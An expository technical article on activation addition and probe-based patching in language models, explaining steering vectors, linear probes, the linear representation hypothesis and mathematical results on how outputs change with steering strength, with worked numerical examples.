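# Linearity assumptions in activation addition and probe-based patching

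## How the two edits work and what they assume

Activation addition and probe-based patching both change what a neural network does while it runs, without retraining it. In activation addition, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In probe-based patching, the experimenter first trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations, and then alters them until the probe's prediction changes. In both cases, the network continues from the altered activations and may produce a different output. Researchers use these edits to control behaviour, for instance to make a language model's text less toxic, and to test claims about how a network works. For example, if a model uses a certain internal signal to track sentiment, then changing that signal should change the sentiment of its text.

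Both edits assume that a concept lies along a straight line in the space of possible internal states, and that the rest of the network responds in proportion to a change along that line. A neural network is a nonlinear function, so neither assumption holds exactly. Finding out how closely they hold, for which concepts, and how far from the unedited state requires mathematics and experiment.

### From text to logits

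A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes at a given layer for a given token position is an activation. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, and each of its activations has 1600 numbers. One can picture such an activation as a point in a space of 1600 dimensions, although the worked examples below use only two.

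Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Later papers credit this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It makes the network convenient to edit, because a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless the output of a layer in between cancels it.

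After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. Most current models also normalise the copy of the stream that each layer takes as input. A matrix called the unembedding then turns the final normalised vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the next-token probabilities as softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), where h_L is the activation after the last layer, LN is the normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

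Suppose that only two outputs are possible, with logits 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are 2, the difference between the logits. Raising the first logit from 0 to 2 increases the first output's probability by 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10, bringing it to 98%. Probabilities are not linear in the logits, so the claims about proportionality below concern logits and log-odds.

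### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, gave the method its name and its simplest form. They start from a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and record the activations at one chosen layer. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the steering vector (strictly, one vector for each token position in the prompts). They multiply it by a number, the steering strength α, run the model on a new prompt, add the result to the activations that enter the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In symbols, with h for an activation on the new prompt and h₊ and h₋ for the activations on the contrasting pair:

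v = h₊ − h₋, and h' = h + αv

One prompt was "I hate you because". The unedited model continued it with an insult. Adding the love-minus-hate vector, without changing any of the model's weights, made it continue with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Turner and colleagues found that adding the activation for the positive prompt alone is less effective than first subtracting the activation for the negative prompt, presumably because an activation also encodes things other than the concept, such as the language, the length of the prompt and the position in the text. "Hate" shares most of this with "Love", so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of it. The experimenter still has to choose a layer and a strength, and Turner and colleagues chose both by trying a grid of values. With a vector for the topic of weddings, the edit already worked at the first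 layer of GPT-2-XL and worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions turned to the topic, compared with about 2% without the edit. The effect was weaker at later layers.

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts also reflects any other differences between them. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) therefore averaged over many examples, which *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) explains as a way to get a more stable direction. Taking the difference of means is now a standard method. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) illustrates it with code safety. If μ₊ is the mean activation over a set of safe prompts and μ₋ is the mean over a set of malicious ones, the vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋.

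In an invented example, three activations with the concept are (3, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2), and three without it are (1, 3), (0, 1) and (2, 2). Paired in that order, they differ by (2, −2), (2, 2) and (2, 0). A vector taken from the first pair alone would lower the second number, and one taken from the second pair alone would raise it by the same amount. The means are (3, 2) and (1, 2), and their difference is (2, 0), so averaging cancels the accidental differences in the second number. However, averaging cannot remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every safe prompt is also longer than its malicious counterpart, the vector will represent length as well as safety.

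*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a set-up typical of current practice. The steering vector is the mean activation on one group of test items minus the mean on the others, rescaled to length one. The experiment adds α times this vector at layer 40, at every token position, while the model generates its answer. The model always picks the most probable token, so differences between outputs don't come from random sampling. A run with α = 0 serves as a control.

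Rescaling the vector to length one changes what α means. With a unit vector, α is the distance the activation moves. With the raw difference of means that Taimeskhanov and colleagues use, α = 1 moves the activation by the average gap between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. A strength of 8 may therefore be a very different intervention in two experiments, and comparing them requires knowing the length of the vector and the usual size of the activations at that layer.

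### Probe-based patching

A probe takes an activation as input and returns a value for some property, such as whether a text is toxic or whether a square on a game board is empty. The experimenter fits the probe to activations from inputs whose property is already known, without changing the network. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, then choose the value the probe should return, change the activation until the probe returns it, and run the remaining layers on the result. In one experiment, they hid nearby cars from a simulated car at a road junction and used a probe for the presence of another car to write the missing information into the first car's activations.

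The simplest probe is linear. Its reading is w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a vector of weights and b is a fixed offset. (The product w·x multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.) For such a probe a formula gives the smallest edit that brings the reading to a target t:

x' = x + ((t − w·x − b)/‖w‖²) w

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. Any edit is the sum of a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the edit longer without changing the reading. So the shortest edit that moves the reading to the target is a multiple of w, and the fraction in the formula is that multiple.

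Take w = (2, 1), b = −1 and x = (1, −2). The reading is 2·1 + 1·(−2) − 1 = −1, so it has to rise by 2 to reach a target of +1. Since ‖w‖² = 5, the edit is 2/5 = 0.4 times w, which is (0.8, 0.4) and has a length of about 0.89. The new activation is (1.8, −1.6), and its reading is 3.6 − 1.6 − 1 = 1. Adding (1, 0), with length 1, or (0, 2), with length 2, would have produced the same reading. All three give the same probe reading but may well affect later layers differently. Choosing the shortest edit is a sensible convention for disturbing the activation as little as possible, but it does not show how the network's own activations move when the property changes.

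Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, prove a version of the formula for a probe with no separate offset and a range of allowed readings instead of a single target. An activation already inside the range stays as it is, and one outside moves to the nearest allowed point. They contrast this with steering by a vector of constant size, which moves every activation equally far, including those already in range. With a linear probe, activation addition shifts every reading by the same amount, while patching sets every reading to the same value. For example, with the probe used above, a second activation, (2, 1), has a reading of 4. Patching it to a target of +1 subtracts (1.2, 0.6), whereas adding the fixed vector (0.8, 0.4) raises its reading to 6.

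The two methods overlap. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rescales the weights of a linear probe to a unit vector and uses that as the steering vector. It computes a separate α for each input by dividing the gap between the target and the current reading by ‖w‖. In the example this gives α = 2/√5, or about 0.89, and the same edit as before. If the activation already meets the target, α is zero. The probe estimates a probability, so the experimenter chooses a probability p and the target reading is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). This is about 2.2 for 90% and about 9.2 for 99.99%. From a starting reading of −1, the second target requires an edit roughly three times as long as the first, although the two probabilities differ by only about 10 percentage points.

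Some properties take several numbers to describe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) probes a small transformer for its probability estimates over three hidden states, so the probe's weights form a matrix W. The smallest edit that changes the readings by a chosen amount δ is (Wᵀ)⁺δ, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that don't have one. With a single reading, this reduces to the formula above.

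For a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, there is in general no closed formula, and gradient steps take over. The experimenter defines a loss L that is large when the reading is far from the target, calculates the direction in which L falls fastest, and moves the activation a short way in that direction:

x ← x − η∇L(x)

where η is the step size. Tucker and colleagues repeat this for a set number of steps or until the loss is below 0.001. Applied to a linear probe, the procedure gives the old answer by a slower route. With the loss ½(w·x + b − t)² and η = 0.1, the first step in the example adds (0.4, 0.2), half of the required edit, the next adds half of what remains, and so on. With a nonlinear probe the gradient can point a different way at each new position, so the path may bend, and two inputs may end up moving in quite different directions.

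Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, edited a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello in this way, through a probe with one hidden layer that reads the state of each square. They changed the activation at the last position in a starting layer and then again in every layer after it, because later layers would otherwise pick up information about the old board from activations that the edit had not touched. (The α in their formula is the step size η and has nothing to do with steering strength.)

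With any probe, success at this stage means only that the probe's output has changed. The model's behaviour may stay the same, as a simple example from Tucker and colleagues shows. Suppose that a classifier encodes "animal or vehicle" identically in two neurons, and that later layers use only one of them. A probe that learned to read the other neuron will be perfectly accurate, but an edit through it won't change the classifier's behaviour. *What if This Modified That?* (2021), the source of the gradient method, treats an edit that changes the probe's output but not the model's as informative, because it reveals a mismatch between the probe and the model.

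### How activation patching differs

Activation patching is a separate technique, despite its name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from another. To find where a model handles a landmark, an experimenter runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces, for example, the output of one layer's feed-forward part with the saved output. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that part matters to the answer. The experimenter repeats this for each part of the network.

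This procedure does not assume linearity. The experimenter does not have to estimate a direction or choose a strength, and the inserted activation is one that the network itself produced on ordinary text. However, the copy carries over every difference between the two prompts, so the experimenter can isolate a concept only by finding prompts that differ in nothing else. Activation addition and probe-based patching are meant to change one property of an activation and leave the others as they were, and they need linearity to do so.

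Emneby and colleagues use an intermediate edit on a language model. They replace only an activation's component along one chosen direction with the same component from another input. This edit still presupposes a direction, but the component always takes a value that a real input had.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for these edits is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. It grew out of work on word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word2vec vectors could solve analogies. For example, if you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word to the result is "queen". This suggests that the difference between male and female is roughly the same vector for different words. Word2vec gives each word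 one fixed vector, and the hypothesis extends the idea to the activations inside a deep network, which depend on the whole text so far. The Othello network became one of the better-known cases after *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation of the board and edited it by vector arithmetic.

Applied to a single concept, the hypothesis gives the direction assumption: the values of the concept lie along one straight line. If everything else about the input stays fixed and the concept takes the value c, then

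h(c) ≈ h₀ + c·d

for some starting point h₀ and some direction d. For a concept with only two values this is nearly empty, since any two points lie on a line. It has content for graded concepts such as age, temperature or degree of politeness. To test it, one averages the activations for each of several values and looks at how the averages lie. If they trace an arc, the assumption is false for that concept, and a straight step from one end to the other passes through places where no average lies. *The Shape of Beliefs*, to give it its short title, reports such a case for numerical estimates, where steering in a straight line took the outputs away from the intended ones; *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares it with steering along the curve.

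A good linear probe does not establish the linearity assumption. For example, a linear probe can correctly order points along a quarter circle, because their first coordinate rises steadily from one end to the other, even though the points do not lie on a line.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) gives the usual argument for the method, which is that if directions correspond to features, then moving activations along them can change behaviour predictably. But the hypothesis only describes how activations are arranged at one layer, and the effect on behaviour depends on the layers that come after.

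An imaginary network whose activations are pairs of numbers (c, s) illustrates the gap. The number c is how favourable an adjective is, and s is −1 if the sentence negates the adjective and +1 if it does not. The concept c has its own axis, so the hypothesis holds for it exactly. The later layers compute the product c·s, which is how favourable the whole sentence is. Adding (1, 0) to the activation therefore raises the output by 1 for "the film was good" and lowers it by 1 for "the film was not good".

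What fails here is the same-vector assumption, that one vector changes the concept in the same way for every input. Write ℓ(h) for the log-odds between two outputs of interest, say "Yes" and "No", as a function of the activation h at the edited layer. The assumption is then that

ℓ(h + αv) − ℓ(h) is about the same for every h

at any given α. One tests it by running each of many prompts twice, with the vector and without it, and comparing the changes. A wide spread counts against it, and inputs that move the wrong way count against it more heavily. Turner and colleagues state the assumption openly. They think that the direction for something like love versus hate stays approximately the same across a broad class of inputs, and they take the success of their method as evidence of this in the limited contexts that they examined.

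Another failure occurs in the imaginary network if the later layers compute only s. A probe will still find the concept c, but adding (1, 0) does nothing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes something close to this in two language models, Gemma and OLMo. Certain concepts were present in the residual stream, but steering with them had no effect until late layers, where their directions lined up with the output.

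Or let the later layers give "Yes" a fixed bonus as soon as c exceeds 0.5. A push that stops short of the threshold changes nothing, and a push beyond it changes no more than one that just crosses it. This violates the proportional-response assumption, that later layers turn the added vector into a change in the output scores that is proportional to α:

ℓ(h + αv) − ℓ(h) ≈ α·s(h)

where s(h) is a slope that may depend on the input. One tests it by plotting the log-odds against α for a single input. A bend, a flat stretch or a reversal counts against it. The assumption is independent of the previous one. In the example with the negated adjective, the response is exactly proportional for each sentence, with slopes of +1 and −1; conversely, every input might follow the same curve, and the curve might not be straight.

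### Proportional response as a first-order approximation

One reason to expect proportional response does not depend on the linear representation hypothesis at all. The layers after the edit, together with the normalisation and the unembedding, make up a function of h, and any smooth function looks straight from close enough. Taylor's theorem makes this exact:

ℓ(h + αv) = ℓ(h) + α ∇ℓ(h)·v + ½α² vᵀHv

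The gradient ∇ℓ(h) lists how fast the log-odds change as each number in h changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between h and h + αv, and it measures curvature. If the last term is small enough to ignore, dropping it leaves the proportional-response assumption, with slope s(h) = ∇ℓ(h)·v.

This slope is specific to one h. The theorem doesn't imply that two different inputs have the same slope, so the same-vector assumption needs separate support. The slope may also be zero, in which case the approximation is still valid but the edit is useless. The error comes from the neglected term, which grows with α², while the remaining term grows with α. If the curvature stays about the same, doubling α therefore doubles the error relative to the effect.

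The approximation is exact if only a matrix W follows the edit, because the logits are then W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, a straight line in α. The simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse has this form. A real transformer has at least a normalisation between the edit and W, which is enough to make the logits nonlinear in α. Suppose normalisation divides the vector by its length, h = (3, 4), and the score is the first number after normalisation. The score is 0.6 before the edit, and its slope along v = (1, 0) at α = 0 is 0.128. The straight line therefore predicts 0.728 at α = 1, where the true value is 0.707, and 1.24 at α = 5, where the true value is 0.894. The true score cannot exceed 1, however large α becomes.

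*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses a shorter approximation, C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d), where d is the added vector and C is the normalisation followed by the unembedding. For RMSNorm, the commonly used normalisation, the approximation is exact if the scaling factor stays fixed, and it becomes less accurate as the edit changes the vector's length. The formula also leaves out the effect of the layers between the edit and the output. Perturbation studies can test how well the Taylor approximation fits real networks by shifting activations by measured amounts and recording the response.

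*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives proportional response from the linear representation hypothesis, but it needs two extra premises. It starts from a strong form of the hypothesis, in which an activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors nearly at right angles to one another. It then assumes that the probability of a concept is a logistic function of a linear readout of the activation, and that the weights of this readout point along the concept's own vector. Under these assumptions, adding m times the vector changes the log-odds by a constant times m, for every activation. The result is correct, but it depends mostly on the two added premises, which together assume that whatever turns activations into beliefs is itself a linear probe aligned with the steering vector.

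### Edits larger than ordinary differences

The remaining assumption, the range assumption, is that the other three still hold when the size of the edit, |α|·‖v‖, exceeds the usual distance between natural activations, those that the network produces on ordinary inputs without any edit. Evidence against it would be a response that follows a straight line for small α but departs from it for large α, or a vector that has similar effects on most inputs at low strength but erratic effects at high strength.

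A network can satisfy all the other assumptions and still violate this one. Suppose that in the imaginary activations (c, s), c lies between 0 and 1 on all ordinary text, and the later layers compute min(c, 1). The response is exactly proportional to c and the same for every input within that range, but it stops increasing once c passes 1. No study of natural activations, however thorough, would reveal this ceiling, and training did not constrain how the network behaves at c = 10.

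Ordinary practice often relies on this assumption. Turner and colleagues report that their method typically uses strengths between 3 and 15, where a strength of 1 adds the full difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts. A strength of 10 therefore moves the activations ten times as far along that direction as the distance between the two prompts. The result may still be within the range of activations the network has produced, because the prompts can be as similar as "Love" and "Hate", and unrelated texts may lie much further apart.

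Probe-based patching is less likely to push an activation outside the natural range, because the probe's current reading and the target determine the length of the edit, and the experimenter can choose a target that natural inputs reach. But even a short edit can produce an unnatural activation. The smallest edit for a linear probe changes the activation only along w. If the probe distinguishes Spanish text from English, this edit can give an English sentence's activation a component along w that is typical of Spanish, but it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Perhaps no sentence in either language would produce that combination.

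## Mathematical analyses of how the output changes with steering strength

In the simplest case, only the unembedding and the softmax follow the edit, so the logits are exactly linear in α. If w_z is the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token z, the log-odds between two tokens y and z are

log(p_y / p_z) = (w_y − w_z)·h + α (w_y − w_z)·v

The last term is proportional to α and does not contain h, so proportional response and the same-vector assumption both hold exactly in this case. The probabilities still change nonlinearly with α, and some rise and then fall.

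### An example with three tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and −2, and each unit of α adds 0 to the first logit, 1 to the second and 2 to the third.

| α | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, −2 | 72%, 27%, 1% |
| 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| 5 | 2, 6, 8 | 0.2%, 12%, 88% |

The middle token's probability doubles and then drops to less than half of its starting value, although its logit rises steadily. The probability drops because the third token's logit rises faster and the three probabilities have to add up to one. Someone who plotted only the middle token's probability might wrongly conclude that the network responds nonlinearly, or that the vector stops working at α = 2.

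A short formula locates the turning point. If s_z is the slope of token z's logit, then

dp_z/dα = p_z (s_z − s̄)

where s̄ is the average slope, weighted by the probabilities at that α. A token gains probability while its slope is above the average and loses it afterwards. In the example s̄ is 0.29 at α = 0, exactly 1 at α = 2 and 1.88 at α = 5, so the middle token, whose slope is 1, peaks at α = 2. The average never falls as α increases, because its own derivative is the variance of the slopes, and a variance cannot be negative. Several of the proofs below rest on this fact.

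### Park and colleagues' account of linear representation

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use the same set-up to define the linear representation hypothesis precisely, and they prove how three claims that had gone by that name are related: that differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" point in the same direction, that a linear probe can read a concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

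The concepts in this analysis have two values and affect which word comes next. Male/female, for example, is a collection of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" that differ only in gender. The concept has a direction g if, for every pair, subtracting the first word's unembedding vector from the second's gives a positive multiple of g. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then a positive number times g·h, where h is the model's final hidden state. The number can differ between pairs, so adding a single vector to h may shift the log-odds for "king"/"queen" and the French pair "roi"/"reine" by different amounts, though always in the same direction.

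A steering vector should also leave other concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. They prove that if v is a steering vector for gender in their sense, then v·g is positive when g is the gender direction and zero when g is the direction of any concept separable from gender. Adding a positive multiple of v therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", and adding a negative multiple makes it less likely, but neither changes the odds between "king" and "roi".

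An invented example shows why v need not equal g. Let the unembedding vectors be (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender direction is then (1, 0) and the French direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by the same amount and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged. The direction that changes only gender, (1, −1), is therefore 45 degrees from the direction used to read gender, (1, 0).

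They would coincide if the two concept directions were at right angles, but Park and colleagues point out that nothing in the training objective makes them so. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and every activation by the inverse of its transpose leaves all output probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so the objective is the same in both sets of coordinates. This complicates probe-based patching, because the formula for the smallest edit measures length in whatever coordinates the network happens to have. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

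To fix this, Park and colleagues use a different inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that puts separable concepts at right angles. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Under this assumption, they can use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and multiplying g by this inverse gives a steering vector. For the four words above, the result is (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1). Other choices satisfy the same conditions, and Park and colleagues have no principle for preferring this one. They report that experiments on the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 support their account. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles they observe also appear where they should not. If so, finding two concepts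 at right angles is weak evidence that a model can change one without the other.

The theorem's prediction that unrelated concepts stay unchanged also applies only to the odds within a pair of words. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the prediction for the unrelated concept's total probability and calls it causal selectivity. But if French had more feminine words than English, a push towards "female" would raise the total probability of French even though the odds within every pair stayed the same.

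### Steering with a difference of means

Park and colleagues' theorem applies to a vector that satisfies their conditions exactly, but experimenters mostly use a difference of means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze the effect of steering with this difference in a model simple enough to solve.

They divide the vocabulary into groups of equal size, one for each concept. Their example has nine tokens: three lowercase letters, three uppercase letters and three Greek letters. A context contains tokens from only one group, such as "aab", but the next token can come from any group. Each token has one probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all others. The model has no layers. It stores a vector h for each context, which training can set freely, and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. They assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data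 perfectly. To check that this is attainable, they trained such a model on a dataset where the lowest possible loss is about 1.3317, and it reached 1.3318. They acknowledge that the data are less realistic, because real contexts mix concepts and few abstract concepts correspond to a fixed set of words.

Since the logits are linear in h, adding α times a difference of mean activations adds α times the difference of the mean logits. After perfect training those logits are the logarithms of known probabilities, up to a constant that the softmax ignores. The steered probability of token z is therefore proportional to

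p(z) · e^(αM(z))

where p(z) is its unsteered probability and M(z) is the average of its log-probability over the positive contexts minus the average over the negative ones. M takes the place of the slopes in the three-token example. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that it is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

In an invented example, each letter has a probability of 30% after its own group and 1/60, or 1.67%, after the others. Lowercase contexts are the positives and uppercase ones the negatives, so M is log 18, about 2.89, for lowercase letters, −2.89 for uppercase letters and 0 for Greek ones. Steering an uppercase context with α = 1 gives exactly the predictions of a lowercase context. The Greek letters, which are not part of the contrast, go from 1.67% each to 3.5% at α = 0.5, return to 1.67% at α = 1 and fall to 0.1% at α = 2.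 At α = 2, each lowercase letter has a probability of 33.2%, higher than after any context in the data. So even in a model where everything is linear, a strength above 1 can take the output outside the range that training covered.

In general, as α increases, a token's probability rises to a single peak and then declines, unless its M is the highest or lowest. Tokens with the highest M gain probability throughout and end up with all of it, while those with the lowest M lose probability throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it, so over some range of α the unrelated tokens lose probability while the target tokens still gain it. The position of each peak depends on the context, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues take as a reason to choose α separately for each prompt.

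The total probability of the target concept's tokens always rises with α and follows an S-shaped curve. The slope of its log-odds is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. If that difference were constant, the curve would be exactly logistic, but it usually changes. For example, if the second and third tokens of the earlier example form a concept, its probability is 28%, 79% and 99.8% at α = 0, 2 and 5. The slope of its log-odds grows from 1.05 to 1.27 to 1.88 as probability within the concept shifts from the second token to the third. So if a concept covers several tokens, a bend in its log-odds does not show that the later layers violate proportional response.

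Among the other concepts, those with the lowest M lose probability throughout, and those containing neither the highest nor the lowest M go to zero at both extremes of α, as the Greek letters do. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the latter return to their unsteered probability, but their theorem and proof give zero.) They note a slight disagreement with Park and colleagues' result that off-target concepts stay constant, and suspect that the model assumptions and the definition of a concept's probability explain it. The definition seems to explain most of it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assign each token to exactly one concept, so one concept can gain probability only if others lose it. Park and colleagues' theorem is about concepts that a single word can combine, as "reine" combines French and female.

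Steering also raises this model's cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text, which is lower when the model predicts better. Near α = 0, the increase is ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. In the three-token example, if the unsteered probabilities are the true ones, the variance is 0.233, and cross-entropy rises by 0.0012 at α = 0.1 and by 0.0049, about four times as much, at α = 0.2. The increase has no term proportional to α because perfect training has already minimized the loss, so its slope at α = 0 is zero in every direction.

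Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance, meaning that it makes the model worse at predicting the training text. The model could still get better at whatever the experimenter wanted. The result also depends on perfect training. If a real model's loss still slopes along v, a small enough push in one direction will reduce the loss.

### Why normalisation limits the effect

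The simplified model omits normalisation, which has a large effect at large α. In the earlier example, normalisation divides (3, 4) + α(1, 0) by its length, giving (0.6, 0.8) at α = 0 and about (0.99, 0.12) at α = 30. If the activation starts at (−3, 4) instead, the result moves from (−0.6, 0.8) to about (0.99, 0.15), so the two results are far apart at α = 0 but nearly identical at α = 30.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens in a full transformer. With the edit in place, the residual stream after the last layer is

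h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything that the later layers add. Each of these layers normalises the vector before its attention and feed-forward parts use it, so the input to those parts has a limited size however large α is, and so does what they add. Only αv grows without limit. After the final normalisation nothing is left of the sum but the direction of v, and the logits approach W_U LN(v), or W_U LN(−v) when α is large and negative. The proof requires that the edit add a nonzero vector at every token position. (If a model uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the numbers first, the vector must also be nonzero after that subtraction.)

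The limit does not depend on the prompt, so every input ends up with the same distribution over next tokens, and the cross-entropy levels off. In the model without normalisation, the cross-entropy would keep rising. In the three-token example, it is 4.3 above its starting value at α = 5 and rises by a further 1.6 to 1.7 with each unit of α.

For transformers of this kind, the range assumption cannot hold at every steering strength. The logits approach a fixed limit, so for any vector that has an effect, they must stop changing in proportion to α at some strength. The proof does not give that strength. In the two-dimensional example, the breakdown depends on how α compares with 5, the length of the original activation, but in a real network the layers in between may stop responding linearly at a much smaller α.

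### Tests on eleven language models

A proof about an idealised model is useful mainly for interpreting experiments. For instance, a token's probability can rise and then fall even when every logit is linear in steering strength, so such a curve is not evidence that a real network is nonlinear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested whether real networks follow the predicted curves, using eleven models. These ranged from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion.

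The experiments used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 passages expressing each one. The negative examples were either passages expressing the opposite or texts the tested model generated from an empty prompt. The experiments added the difference between the two sets' mean activations at one layer, at every position of the prompt.

The predicted pattern for individual tokens appeared across models and concepts. Of the eight tokens with the highest probability at α = 200, most rose to a peak and then declined, while a few kept rising. Tokens selected this way are likely to have risen at some point, but the selection does not guarantee a decline. Most of them were also related to the concept ("happiness" and "laughter" for joy, "cardiovascular" for medicine), though less often when the edit was at an early layer. The real models matched the theory's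 explanation for the pattern less well than the pattern itself. In the theory, the tokens that become most probable at large α are those with the highest M. This was generally true at the final layer of the real models but generally not at intermediate layers. That is roughly what one would expect, because only normalisation and a matrix multiplication follow the final layer.

To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and had Gemma 3 12B label every completion as containing the concept or not. Most curves of this frequency against steering strength were S-shaped. In their appendix, they describe the prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". Edits at early layers gave more erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and harder concepts such as lying gave messier curves than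 joy did. In some cases, a punctuation mark became the most probable token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated.

In another departure, the concept's measured probability rose, fell and rose again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced one case, evil in Gemma 3 1B, to the labelling. At low strengths the model produced words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A more precise instruction to the judge removed much of the early spike. The diagnosis is plausible, but it does not explain the erratic early layers, and they wrote the new instruction after seeing the misfit. The original instruction also accepted any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so the outputs at the upper end of an S-curve may be incoherent text related to the concept.

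The predictions for cross-entropy matched the experiments best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose on both sides of α = 0 in all the models and levelled off at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as α increased. The main patterns remained when the experimenters used only ten positive and ten negative texts. They recommend finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, staying below it, and within that range maximising the concept's presence while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a set limit.

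### Steering as a change of prior

When only two single-token outputs compete, the average M inside and outside the concept cannot vary, and the S-curve becomes exactly logistic. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, studies a case of this kind and arrives at the same curve from Bayes' rule. For a concept c and its complement c′, the rule is

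log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log-odds after the input x. The right side contains the prior log-odds (those before any input) and the evidence that x provides.

Under the previous section's premises, the log-odds of a concept with vector d are aβ + b, where β is the amount of d in the activation, a is ‖d‖² and b is an offset. Adding αd therefore raises the log-odds by aα for every input. This has the form of a change in the prior, which is how they interpret steering.

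Examples in the prompt, by contrast, count as evidence. If the prompt contains N questions with answers that fit the concept, each further one makes the concept more credible, but with diminishing returns, for which they use a power of N. The full model is

log-odds = aα + b + γN^κ

with κ below 1. It predicts how many examples a prompt needs before the concept becomes more likely than not. With invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the answer is 16 examples without steering, 9 at α = 1 and 25 at α = −1.

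Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. For each persona, they used 1000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The answer matching the persona was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest, so a general tendency to agree would not look like the persona. They varied the steering strength and the number of examples (up to 128), fitted the four parameters, and predicted the results at strengths left out of the fit. The average correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, and the correlation for the number of examples at which the persona takes over was 0.97. They found similar results for personas that the model adopts more readily and for a task with scrambled sentiment labels.

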